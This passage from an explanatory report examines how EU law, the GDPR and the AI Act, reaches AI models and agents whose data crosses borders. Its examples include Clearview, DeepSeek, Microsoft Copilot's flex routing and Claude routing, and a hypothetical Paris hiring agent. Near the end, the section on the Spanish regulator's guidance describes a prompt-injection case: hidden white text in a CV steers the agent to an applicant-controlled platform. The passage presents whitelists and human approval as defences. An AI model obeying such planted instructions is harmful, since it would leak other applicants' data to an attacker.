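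The regulator appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled in its favor. The judges held that the exemption did not protect a private company merely because it sold its services to foreign states. They also found that Clearview itself monitored behavior, since collecting and sorting people's images for possible later use counted as monitoring. They sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide Clearview's remaining objections to the fine. By then more than three years had passed since the fine, and the case had dealt only with whether the regulator had the power to impose one.

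Some Europeans have since turned to the people who run the company. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine, it said it was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, on the theory that they knew of the violations and could have stopped them. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Neither effort had produced a penalty by the end of 2025. A conviction would mainly affect managers who travel to Europe. Similarly, Turkey could try the officer of the Lotus only because his ship had docked in Constantinople.

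American courts have had much more effect on Clearview. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a class action settlement that gives people in the database a 23 percent stake in Clearview, because Clearview did not have enough cash to pay them.

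Regulators can also act within their own borders by penalizing local users. In 2021 Sweden's data protection regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about 250,000 euros, because officers had used Clearview without authorization. A police force cannot ignore its own country's regulator. Such fines can help close a local market to the company, but they can't make it delete the face images it already has.

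### Which measures changed something

Governments can restrict an app through app stores when the companies that run the stores cooperate. DeepSeek itself took down its app in Italy and suspended downloads in South Korea, while Apple and Google refused Berlin's request to remove the app. Apple and Google have usually obeyed direct government orders, removing LinkedIn from their Russian stores in 2017 after Russia blocked the site, and TikTok from their Indian stores in 2020. But people who have already installed an app can often keep using it, and a chatbot is usually available through a website too.

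A state can order internet providers to block the website. India did this to TikTok as well, and the service lost around 200 million users there. A government can also block a service on its own network without an outside company's help. The Pentagon blocked DeepSeek on its unclassified network from January 28, 2025, after staff had been using the chatbot for about two days. NASA barred its employees from using DeepSeek with agency data or over agency networks. People sometimes evade location-based blocks, but a block still makes a service less convenient and keeps most ordinary users away.

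South Korea got the fullest cooperation because DeepSeek wanted to offer its app there. Other countries cannot count on the same cooperation. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek's downloads rose 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release. They cite Microsoft estimates that put its market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia, and they conclude that a company can now grow very large while treating Western markets as optional.

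### When an agent calls the model

An agent can use a model without an app store, because its software sends requests over the internet to a programming interface (API), a web address meant for other programs. If the hiring agent in Paris used a DeepSeek model, the applicant's CV could reach the model in several ways.

| How the agent reaches the model | Who receives the CV | What France could act on |
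|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own API | DeepSeek in China | The developer, the employer, or the network connection |
| An intermediary that offers many models | The intermediary, then whichever company runs the model | The developer or the employer |
| A copy on an American cloud | The cloud provider | The developer, the employer, or the provider's French business |
| A copy on the developer's own server | Nobody else | The developer |
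| The skills platform in Singapore, whose agent uses DeepSeek | The platform, then DeepSeek | The employer's dealings with the platform |

A network block could stop calls to DeepSeek's own API. However, governments usually direct such blocks at internet providers for homes and phones, and the agent's developer may use a data center with a different connection. A block also fails if the agent uses an intermediary such as OpenRouter, an American service that offers hundreds of models through one interface. Unless the developer limits the choice, OpenRouter chooses which company runs the model, largely by price and availability. The traffic leaving France looks the same whether the model runs in Virginia or Hangzhou.

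France doesn't need to find that server if it can act on the employer, as India's central bank does with the payment companies it licenses. The French regulator could order the employer to suspend the transfer, as Ireland's regulator ordered TikTok to do, and fine the employer if it refused. The law would also be clearer than it was in Berlin, because an employer that sends an applicant's CV to DeepSeek is making a transfer. Under the reasoning in the TikTok judgment, the employer would normally have to show that the data stayed protected in China.

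The developer could comply by removing DeepSeek from the agent's options or by restricting the intermediary to approved hosts. Complying would be harder with the platform in Singapore, which may switch models from week to week. Unless a contract requires the platform to disclose its model, the developer could reliably comply only by dropping the platform.

None of this would retrieve a CV that had already arrived. DeepSeek would hold it in China and might have passed it on, as it did with Korean users' text. The regulator would then have to ask for deletion, and the company might agree if it wanted French customers enough.

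## Microsoft Copilot: model calls that leave the European Union

DeepSeek's users sent their text straight to a Chinese company. European businesses more often reach AI models through a large supplier that has promised to keep their data in Europe. Microsoft is one of the largest, because its Copilot assistant works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Copilot's agents include Researcher, which collects and compares material over many steps, and Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer office tasks. Companies also build their own agents in Copilot Studio. In 2026 Microsoft made two changes that let model calls from these products leave the EU. It added Anthropic's models as a subcontracted service, and it began sending calls abroad when its European data centers were full.

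### What the EU Data Boundary promises

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's promise to store and process its business customers' data inside the EU and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). According to Microsoft's change log, the promise covered customer data, such as emails and documents, from January 2023. Microsoft added pseudonymized personal data, in which codes replace names, in January 2024, and the information that customers give its support staff in February 2025. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, explains in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that eligible customers get all this in their contract at no extra charge.

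European law does not require the Boundary. The GDPR lets a company send personal data abroad if it meets the conditions for a transfer, so Itdaily's *Microsoft keeps Copilot data within the EU by default* goes too far in reporting that Microsoft must keep the data in Europe to comply. If a call leaves the Boundary when it shouldn't, Microsoft has broken its contract, but that doesn't necessarily mean anyone has broken the GDPR. Many customers have made similar promises to others, though. A hospital or bank may have told its regulator or clients that their data stays in the EU, and it depends on Microsoft to keep that promise.

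The Boundary does not protect data from American court orders. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened.

Microsoft also publishes a list of data flows that leave the Boundary, and the promise does not cover them. It added Anthropic's models to the list on January 7, 2026, and a set of Copilot transfers on April 3.

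### Claude as a subcontracted model

Copilot first ran on OpenAI's models, which Microsoft hosts itself. In September 2025 Microsoft began to offer Anthropic's Claude models as well. Administrators had to accept Anthropic's commercial terms to use Claude, so the customer had a second contract.

On January 7, 2026, Anthropic became Microsoft's subprocessor. Since then, Microsoft's data protection terms have covered Claude in Copilot, and Microsoft has supervised Anthropic's work. This gave customers one company to hold responsible, but Microsoft excluded Claude from the EU Data Boundary and from its commitments to process data within a single country, an option it has offered for Copilot in 15 countries.

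Microsoft switched Claude on by default for most commercial customers but left it off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK. Customers there who had already accepted Anthropic's terms had to opt in again.

According to Berry (2026), in *Data Risks*, Anthropic processes Copilot data mostly in data centers belonging to Amazon and Google. If an employee in Lyon asks Copilot to compare two contracts and Claude does the work, the text may pass through Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon, although the employer has a contract only with Microsoft.

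In spring 2026 Microsoft added a separate setting for Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in the summer. Microsoft turned this one on by default for customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK who had joined after March 25, 2026, although the processing again took place outside the Boundary. It told older customers to check their default in the Message Center, where it posts notices to administrators. One notice, copied in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, said Claude would be turned on on May 4. Yet on April 30 Microsoft (2026) announced that Claude for editing Word documents would be off by default in the same regions. An administrator who left Claude off in January could easily have assumed that no further action was needed, and by May the company's spreadsheets might have been processed outside the Boundary.

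### Flex routing

The other change, flex routing, does not depend on Claude. It lets Microsoft send some model calls to the United States, Canada or Australia when demand for Copilot exceeds the capacity of its European data centers. Stored data stays in the Boundary, except for what Microsoft describes as limited pseudonymized data, which it may keep elsewhere for security and operations. Microsoft encrypts the text in transit and in storage, but the model has to process it unencrypted.

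Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026) explains that before the model runs, Copilot searches the organization's emails and files for relevant material. It then sends what it finds to the model, along with the user's question, its own instructions and metadata. A manager who asks for a summary of a staff complaint may therefore send the complaint itself to Sydney.

Reports differ on when this routing began. Microsoft's notice to customers, copied in itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*, gives April 17, while Collab365's *Microsoft routes some EU Copilot requests outside Europe* gives May 1. The notice is the better evidence. Microsoft retired an older Anthropic setting on May 1, which may explain the later date.

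Accounts also differ on which customers had flex routing on by default, because Microsoft sent two versions of the notice. One said that flex routing was on unless customers turned it off, while the other, which a Dutch reader quoted under the Office 365 IT Pros article, said that customers had to turn it on. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* gives the likely reason: Microsoft had told the Dutch news site Tweakers that large companies, schools and public bodies might have to opt in. Itdaily, citing the same statement, described a general switch from opt-out to opt-in. That is probably too broad, because Microsoft's documentation in June still had flex routing on by default for eligible customers who had joined after March 25, and referred older customers to their own notices.

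Microsoft allowed itself up to a week to apply a change of setting, so a company that switched flex routing off on April 17 might still have had calls leave the European Union until April 24. The setting is also either on or off, so a customer can't accept Canada and refuse Australia, although EU law treats them differently. The European Commission has adequacy decisions for commercial organizations in Canada and for American companies in the Data Privacy Framework. It has none for Australia, so Microsoft would normally need standard contractual clauses and an assessment of Australian law to send data there.

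Microsoft says flex routing keeps Copilot from slowing down at busy times, and that any administrator can turn it off. Office 365 IT Pros objects mainly to its being on by default. European customers used to assume that anything affecting where their data went would come switched off, and now they have to check every notice. The complaint seems fair, particularly for small firms where reading the Message Center is nobody's job.

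### The position in December 2026

On November 5 Microsoft announced that Claude in Copilot would move inside the Boundary by the end of the year. On December 9 Microsoft will switch Claude on for organizations in the EU and EFTA that have not chosen a setting, but Claude will stay off where an administrator has explicitly refused it, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). On the same day, Microsoft will remove the option to allow Claude only in the Office apps. Organizations that use this option will move to "All users" unless they choose another setting first, according to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026).

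The new default also applies to British customers, but the UK is outside the Boundary, and Anthropic will process their data in the United States, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*.

| Customer | Flex routing | Claude in Copilot before December 9 | Claude from December 9, if nobody has chosen a setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU or EFTA, joined after March 25, 2026 | On | On in Office apps, off elsewhere | On, moving inside the Boundary |
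| EU or EFTA, older small or medium-sized business | Generally on since April 17 | Off, except perhaps in Office apps | On, moving inside the Boundary |
| EU or EFTA, older large company, school or public body | May be off | Off, except perhaps in Office apps | On, moving inside the Boundary |
| United Kingdom | No such setting | Off, except in Office apps for some customers | On, processed in the United States |

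Lamanna's announcement does not cover flex routing, so a customer who wants calls to Claude to stay in Europe at busy times would be wise to turn that off too.

Anthropic's most advanced models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, remain off by default everywhere. Anthropic keeps the data from these models, in most cases for up to 30 days. Topedia Blog points out that Anthropic stores this data outside the customer's agreement with Microsoft, so an administrator who turns the models on gives up Microsoft's data protection terms for those calls.

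### What the customer must know about each subcontractor

Article 28 of the GDPR lets a processor send personal data abroad only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires the transfer. Microsoft's data protection terms treat the customer's configuration of the product as part of those instructions. A setting an administrator never opened can therefore count as an instruction to process data in Australia. This helps Microsoft show it had permission, but it is poor evidence that anyone at the customer decided to allow this.

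Similarly, when a processor adds a subcontractor, a customer that has given general authorization accepts the new firm by not objecting in time. Customers of large cloud companies usually give this kind of authorization. If the contract instead requires specific authorization for each firm, silence counts as a refusal.

Denmark's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board which companies in the chain of processors a customer has to be able to identify. In Opinion 22/2024, adopted in October 2024, the board said that the customer, as controller, should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and subprocessor readily available, even when the processing is low-risk. Each processor should supply this information and keep it up to date.

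The controller must also verify that every firm in the chain offers sufficient guarantees to protect the data. It can check less closely when the risk to people is low. It can start with the information its processor provides, but must ask further questions if that information looks incomplete or wrong. It doesn't have to collect every subcontract. If a subprocessor sends data out of the European Economic Area, that subprocessor should prepare the legal documents, including any assessment of the foreign country's law. The controller should review them and be able to show them to a regulator.

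The employer in Lyon therefore needs to know about both Anthropic and Anthropic's cloud providers. It can work out the chain from the subprocessor lists that Microsoft and Anthropic publish. These lists include the firms that might handle a call, but the employer would still not know which data center had answered a particular one.

Several parties can be responsible if Amazon's staff mishandle a contract that Copilot sent to Claude. Microsoft is fully liable to the employer for Anthropic's failure to meet its duties, and Anthropic must answer to Microsoft for Amazon, its subcontractor. A person whose data was in the contract can claim compensation from the employer, which may recover the money from whichever firm was at fault, within any limits they have agreed. A regulator can also fine the employer. In December 2023, in a case about a Lithuanian health app, the EU's Court of Justice held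 that a controller can be fined for what a processor does on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way the controller could not reasonably have agreed to.

The European Commission itself has failed to comply with such rules. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions under a law much like the GDPR, found that the Commission had not specified clearly enough which personal data Microsoft 365 could collect and for what purposes, or ensured that data stayed protected after leaving the European Economic Area. The supervisor ordered it to suspend data flows to Microsoft and its subprocessors in countries without an adequacy decision. The supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission had changed its contract and restricted where the data could go. The Commission needed more than a year to fix these problems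 despite its lawyers and great bargaining power, so a small company can hardly negotiate its own terms.

The board's opinion assumes that the controller can identify each firm before that firm receives any data. When an agent picks its tools during a task, this is possible only if someone has already checked every operator in its catalogue. For the hiring agent in Paris, the employer would need details of the Singapore platform before the agent could choose it, at least if the platform acts as a processor.

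### Setting the location of each call

Copilot administrators choose one location policy for the whole organization. Developers who call a model directly have finer control over location. A fixed location costs roughly the same at three of the main suppliers.

Anthropic's parameter for where inference runs accepted two values when it launched in February 2026, "global" and "us". A European developer who wanted Claude to run in Europe therefore had to buy it through a cloud provider such as Amazon. OpenAI sets the region for each project, a group of calls under one account. Calls from a European project go to a separate European web address, and OpenAI runs the model in that region. In some other regions, OpenAI has promised only to store the data locally, so the developer needs to check which promise applies.

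On Amazon Bedrock, the model identifier also determines whether a call stays in one region or one geography, or can go anywhere. Microsoft's Azure offers a similar choice. According to Microsoft's change log, Azure added a "global" option in July 2024 that may send customer data outside the EU Data Boundary.

| Supplier | Where a call runs if the developer chooses no region | How to fix the region | Extra cost on recent models in 2026 |
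|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any available geography | A parameter in the call, or a rule for a whole workspace | About 10 percent for the United States |
| OpenAI | No promised region | A regional project and web address | About 10 percent |
| Amazon | No single default, since the identifier sets it | A regional or EU identifier | About 10 percent more than the global one |

At these prices, a task that uses 5 euros' worth of model calls would cost 5.50 euros with the region fixed. The difference is small for one job applicant, but a company that spends a million euros a year on calls would pay another 100,000, enough for its finance department to question the expense.

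### Two hundred calls

Suppose each model call has a 1 percent chance of leaving the region. This might happen because the developer's software tries another region whenever the first is busy, which programmers often arrange to avoid errors. For a chatbot that answers one question, 99 percent of tasks stay inside. An agent may need 200 calls for one task, and if the calls are independent, the chance that all of them stay inside is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times:

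0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

About 87 percent of such tasks would send at least one call outside the European Union, and the average task would send two. To keep 99 percent of tasks entirely inside it, the developer would need to cut the chance that any given call leaves to about 1 in 20,000.

One stray call can expose a great deal, since a call near the end of a task may contain everything the agent has collected.

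The assumption that calls leave the EU independently of one another is a poor fit for flex routing. Microsoft sends calls abroad at times of peak demand, which it describes as limited in duration, so calls made close together will tend to stay or leave together. Take 1,000 tasks of 200 calls each, with 1 percent of all calls, or 2,000, leaving. If the calls are independent, about 870 tasks are affected, most of them by only a few calls. If each task is short enough to fall wholly inside or outside a peak, only about 10 tasks are affected, but all their calls leave. A company that has promised its clients EU-only processing would break that promise to far fewer of them in the second case, though for many more calls per affected task.

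A fixed region avoids the problem if the supplier enforces it for every call. Anthropic lets a customer list the permitted geographies for a workspace and rejects calls that ask for any other. Amazon's customers can attach a policy to their account that blocks calls to global identifiers, and OpenAI refuses a regional project's calls if they arrive at the wrong address. No call can then leave the region, however many are made. A developer might still configure the rule wrongly, but there is only one rule to check, whereas a region set in each call could be wrong in any of 200 calls. An outside customer still cannot easily check whether the supplier ran a call where it promised.

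Microsoft's two administration pages for Copilot apply the same principle. If an organization forbids flex routing in its main settings, the people who manage Copilot Studio can't allow it for the agents they build there. If the main settings allow it, those managers can still forbid it for their own agents.

When a fixed region is busy, a call that may not leave it must wait or fail. The developer has to write software that waits, and some users will notice the delay. Flex routing is meant to prevent that delay.

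The rule covers only calls made through the developer's own account. In the Paris chain, the skills platform in Singapore and the salary tool in Zurich each call a model through their own accounts, so every firm in the chain has to fix its region separately. If five firms each had a 95 percent chance of doing this correctly, all five would do so only about 77 percent of the time. The Paris developer can require a fixed region in its contracts with the other four.

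## A hiring agent under the EU's AI Act and GDPR

The developer in Paris can demand a fixed region only from companies it has contracts with, and it may have no contract with the two services that the hiring agent picks from its catalogue during the task. Microsoft's customers can at least read a list of subcontractors in advance.

Two EU laws apply to this agent. The GDPR governs how it handles applicants' data and is fully in force. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems roughly as older EU laws regulate lifts and toys, with checks before sale and supervision afterward. Most of the Act's duties for hiring software will not apply for another year.

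### How the AI Act reaches a foreign tool

The AI Act puts most duties on the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. In the Paris chain, the French developer is the provider of the hiring agent and the employer is its deployer.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk. A tool that only converts CVs to a common format is probably exempt, for example. But a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal traits, cannot be exempt, so the Paris agent is high-risk.

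The Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the seller is. Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign providers and deployers that sell nothing there, if people in the EU use the system's output. Recital 22 explains that a European company could otherwise avoid the Act by sending data lawfully collected in Europe to a foreign contractor, which would run a high-risk system abroad and return only the results.

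The Singapore skills platform fits this description closely. It receives work samples from France, runs its own agent on them and returns a score. But the recital covers output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article covers output that "is used" there, a mismatch that *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) calls slight but material. The platform may receive a request from software and never learn where anyone will read the score. It might then escape the Act under the recital's wording but would not under the article's.

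The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles but not to override them, so the article's wording should prevail. Regulators are still unlikely to pursue a company that could not have known, but a platform that sends its invoices to Paris would struggle to claim that.

The clause's reach is less certain when the platform's agent calls another company's model, whose output goes to Singapore and becomes part of the score. On a broad reading, the employer in Paris uses that output too, and the Act would then cover much of the world's AI industry. On a narrow reading, a company could escape the Act by adding one more foreign step, which is the kind of circumvention the clause is meant to prevent. No court has decided which reading is correct.

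### Roles along the chain

The AI Act and the GDPR divide the same companies into different roles. The table gives the most likely ones.

| Company | Under the AI Act | Under the GDPR | Who could enforce the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer in Paris | Deployer of a high-risk system | Controller | French authorities |
| French developer | Provider of a high-risk system | Processor | French authorities |
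| American model company | Provider of a general-purpose model | Processor | The European Commission, for the duties on models |
| American personality test | Provider of a high-risk system, if AI does the scoring | Processor | French authorities, through the employer or a representative in the EU |
| British identity check | Provider, probably not of a high-risk system | Processor | French authorities, through the employer |
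| Skills platform in Singapore | Provider of a high-risk system | Processor, or controller if it reuses the samples | French authorities, through the developer and the employer |
| Swiss salary tool | Provider, probably not of a high-risk system | Possibly none | French authorities, through the developer |

The identity check probably falls outside the high-risk category because the Act exempts systems that only confirm people are who they claim to be. The salary tool estimates what a job pays and doesn't evaluate the applicant. If the personality test adds up answers by a fixed formula, it is not an AI system, but the developer still has duties as its supplier.

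The model company's duties come from the Act's separate rules on general-purpose models. They include giving companies that build on its model the information they need to understand what the model can and cannot do. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July 2026 amendment expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, mainly for systems whose provider also made the model. The French developer buys its model from someone else, so its national authority remains in charge of the agent.

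### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. A few days before that date, Regulation 2026/1744 amended the Act and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin. Selling one copy in time also protects later copies of the same system, until the provider significantly changes the design. The French developer therefore has a reason to sell its agent before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged. It is unclear whether adding forty tools to the catalogue would be a significant design change, though the developer would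 argue that it was not.

Some parts of the Act already apply to the agent. Its bans took effect in February 2025, including one on inferring workers' emotions, which the Commission also applies to recruitment. Since August 2026, a company whose system talks to people must generally design it so that they know they are dealing with AI. According to Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026), the Act's enforcement framework became active that month. For now, though, the GDPR is more useful to an applicant in Paris who objects to what the agent did with a portfolio.

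### A representative in the EU

Like the EU's e-Evidence rules, the AI Act tries to give regulators someone in the EU to deal with. Under Article 22, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before making a high-risk system available on the EU market. The representative must keep the system's technical documents for ten years and give authorities the information they need to check the system. Stephenson Harwood's *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* explains that the aim is for someone in the EU to be able to answer for any system sold there, however the provider distributes it.

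This representative has more at stake than the Vienna firm that DeepSeek appointed under the GDPR, because authorities can fine the representative as well as the provider (Friedl, 2025). A provider that appoints no representative risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and if it does not correct the failure, authorities must restrict or ban the system.

The duty to appoint a representative should work as intended for the personality test, which the employer bought for use in France, but it may not work for the skills platform. The duty depends on making a system available on the EU market, and Recital 22 describes systems that nobody has placed on that market. Read literally, the Act does not require a representative if it covers a provider only because the provider's output reaches Europe. That provider would still have all its other duties, but no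 one in the EU to receive a complaint. If it ignored a fine, France would be in about the same position as the Dutch regulator is with Clearview AI.

### Agreements with suppliers

The Act therefore relies on the French developer to control the services its agent uses. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool, service or component must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 25* shows that a July 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies covered by this rule. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that the rule covers suppliers even if they are not operators of high-risk systems themselves.

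For the personality test, the agreement might cover how the company validated the test, how often it misjudges people, and how the French developer can evaluate it. Such an agreement is routine when a supplier serves the developer for years. But Article 25 has no exception for short relationships, so it also applies to a platform that the agent picks from a catalogue and uses for twenty seconds.

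Open-source tools, other than general-purpose models, are an exception. A developer that downloads a free program for reading CVs and runs it on its own server needs no agreement with the programmers. But if another company runs that program as a paid service, the exception probably doesn't cover the service.

The agreement can be electronic, so a catalogue's operator could require every supplier to sign standard terms before being listed. The AI Office may draft voluntary terms for this purpose. Standard terms would work best for routine matters such as reporting faults. They are less likely to give a provider the information it needs about a particular test, and a supplier that sells a simple database for a few cents a query may see no reason to promise anyone technical access.

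### Monitoring after sale

Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, a provider must also monitor a high-risk system after selling it, by collecting and analyzing data on its performance throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, studying how it interacts with other AI systems. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Publishing on that date would leave providers three months before the duty begins.

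The article mentions only other AI systems, but an agent also uses ordinary databases and web services. These can do as much damage, for example by returning a criminal record that a court has since erased. Recital 155 is broader and includes "other devices and software". The article already obliges the provider to monitor its own system's performance, so a provider that ignored bad data from an ordinary database would probably be in breach even under the narrower wording.

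The developer's duty to monitor is clearer than its ability to do so. Its software can record that the agent sent a portfolio to Singapore and received a score of 62. It can also compare scores across hundreds of applicants and find that people with foreign degrees do worse. But the developer cannot see that the platform replaced its model last Thursday, which may be the cause.

The Act does help prevent logs from disappearing before investigators can use them. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A French regulator that learns of a problem in March could then still find out which platforms the agent contacted in November. But the Act does not require an ordinary foreign database to keep its own records of those calls.

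### New tools and "substantial modification"

Before selling the agent, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For hiring software, the developer does this without an outside inspector. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

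Donnelly's *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break* describes a dilemma about whether an agent's calls to new services are substantial modifications. If they all are, the developer must reassess the agent constantly, which is absurd. If none are, the agent can change greatly without any reassessment. Donnelly works for Enzai, which sells software for complying with AI rules, but the point doesn't depend on that.

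The definition is less restrictive than the dilemma suggests, because an unforeseen change counts only if it also affects compliance or purpose. Adding a second currency converter wouldn't count, but adding a tool that guesses an applicant's personality from a video probably would. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reaches a similar result by arguing that if a developer documents the catalogue, anticipates that the agent will choose from it and tests those choices, each choice is part of the system the developer assessed. On this view, the hard case is behavior that drifts in ways nobody foresaw or can trace, and high-risk agents that drift like this cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

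A catalogue is hard to call documented when the developer fills it from other companies' servers and those companies can change it between tasks. The developer could freeze the catalogue and approve each addition. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a note by the law firm Bristows, gives a practical reason to do so, since a substantial modification can be onerous and may restart the compliance timeline.

An employer can also take on the developer's duties by accident. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, as does anyone who changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If a human resources manager connects an unapproved video analysis tool to the hiring agent, the employer may become responsible for a new conformity assessment. The same could happen at a company that never bought hiring software but tells a general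 office agent to rank 300 applicants. The original provider must normally help the new one by supplying documents, known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Sellers of general agents have good reason to put that in their terms.

### Can a contract cover a tool nobody named?

The question of the unknown supplier arises earlier and more sharply under the GDPR, because the regulation applies to the first CV the agent sends. Singapore has no adequacy decision, so the employer and the developer would ordinarily rely on the standard contractual clauses.

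The clauses have an annex in which the sender and the recipient enter their names, addresses and contact persons and sign. They also have to describe the data, the people it concerns, the purpose, and how long the recipient will keep it. An optional provision, often called the docking clause, lets another company join later by completing the annexes and signing, if the existing parties agree. A contract can therefore cover a tool that was unknown when the developer built the agent, but only if the company providing the tool signs before the data leaves.

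A platform could publish clauses it has already signed, and the agent's software could add the developer's signature before sending any data. This would take a second or two and might well satisfy the formalities. But the parties must also assess the recipient's national law in light of the circumstances of the transfer, including the length of the processing chain and the number of companies involved. After the TikTok judgment in Ireland, a company must be able to show a regulator that it did this. A developer could study Singapore's surveillance laws once and reuse most of the work for every platform there, but it would not know how many companies were involved in the processing for a platform its agent had found a second earlier.

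The other legal routes help with some countries and not with others.

| Route | Could it cover a tool chosen at run time? |
|---|---|
| Adequacy decision for the whole country, as for Switzerland or the United Kingdom | Yes, for the transfer itself |
| Data Privacy Framework | Yes, if the software checks that the American company is on the public list |
| Standard contractual clauses | Only if the recipient has signed and someone has assessed its country's law |
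| Binding corporate rules | No, unless the tool belongs to the same group of companies |
| The applicant's explicit consent | Hardly, because the applicant must know what the consent is for |

Consent is also weak in hiring because an applicant who fears losing the job by refusing does not consent freely. The GDPR separately allows a transfer that is necessary for steps an applicant has requested before signing a contract. But regulators reserve this exception for occasional transfers, and an employer that could have used a test in Lyon would struggle to show that the one in Singapore was necessary.

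Even in Switzerland, the transfer is only part of the problem. A Swiss company that handles personal data on the employer's behalf needs a processor's contract and the employer's authorization. If the agent chooses a company and uses it within the same minute, the employer has no time to object.

The employer also has to know afterward where the data went. The Court of Justice held in January 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that people who ask are normally entitled to the names of those who received their data. If the employer could find out that the platform in Singapore received an applicant's data, it could not just tell the applicant in Paris that the data went to "skills assessment providers."

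### The Spanish regulator's guidance

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, was early to publish detailed guidance on agents under the GDPR. Its 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) treats an agent as a means that a controller chooses for processing data, and the controller remains responsible for that choice. The guidance is general and does not judge any particular use.

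The AEPD determines an outside service's role by asking what role it would have if a person had contacted it without an agent. A service that receives personal data to carry out part of the employer's task is a processor. A service that returns general information and cannot link the request to anyone has no role under the GDPR. The Swiss salary tool might have no role if the request comes from the developer's account and contains only a job title, years of experience and a salary. If the agent adds a name, the tool becomes a processor.

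The AEPD expects the controller to document the data flows and identify the third parties in each system and their roles. The controller must also tell people about new recipients and update its records when the agent adds a foreign transfer. If the agent causes a transfer without the required safeguards, the AEPD tells the controller to consider redesigning the agent or choosing another kind. It does not suggest relaxing these requirements for tools chosen at run time.

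Its main technical answer is a whitelist of approved services that records each service's version and how reliable it should be considered for different purposes. Each task should then have its own narrower list. For example, an agent that checks regulations does not need web access if the company has given it an up-to-date collection of them. The whitelist also stops an agent from calling non-existent services, which language models sometimes invent.

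The AEPD also asks controllers to decide when updates go into use, partly to prevent uncontrolled international transfers. This works for software the developer installs, but the Singapore platform can change its model or cloud provider without the developer's permission, so the version in the catalogue may no longer match the service.

The AEPD's guidance includes a security test called the "Rule of 2". Under this test, a company should not, without further limits, allow an agent that processes unchecked input, can reach sensitive data and acts on its own. The Paris agent has all three properties. It reads CVs from strangers, holds other applicants' files and sends data to outside companies. An applicant could hide an instruction in white text on a white page that directs the agent to a particular skills platform, perhaps one the applicant controls. A whitelist would block an unknown platform,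 and requiring a person to approve the first use of any recipient would block more.

The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions may apply too. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a score from Singapore could count as the decision on an application before any recruiter in Paris sees it. The AEPD says that meaningful human review requires, among other things, authority to change the result, an understanding of how the system reached it, and enough time for each case. A recruiter who approves 200 rejections in an hour, or one every 18 seconds, probably does not have enough time.

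### Jones's argument

In "Agentic Tool Sovereignty" (2025), a post on the European Law Blog, Lloyd Jones argues that neither law was designed for agents that find tools at run time. The title refers to the control that states and companies would need over the tools their agents use across borders, which Jones thinks they are losing. The AI Act's supplier agreements and the GDPR's contracts both assume that the parties know each other before any data moves, but such an agent forms the relationship and completes the transaction at the same time. The conformity assessment happens before the tool is chosen, so it can't examine the tool, and regulators can't act in time to stop the call.

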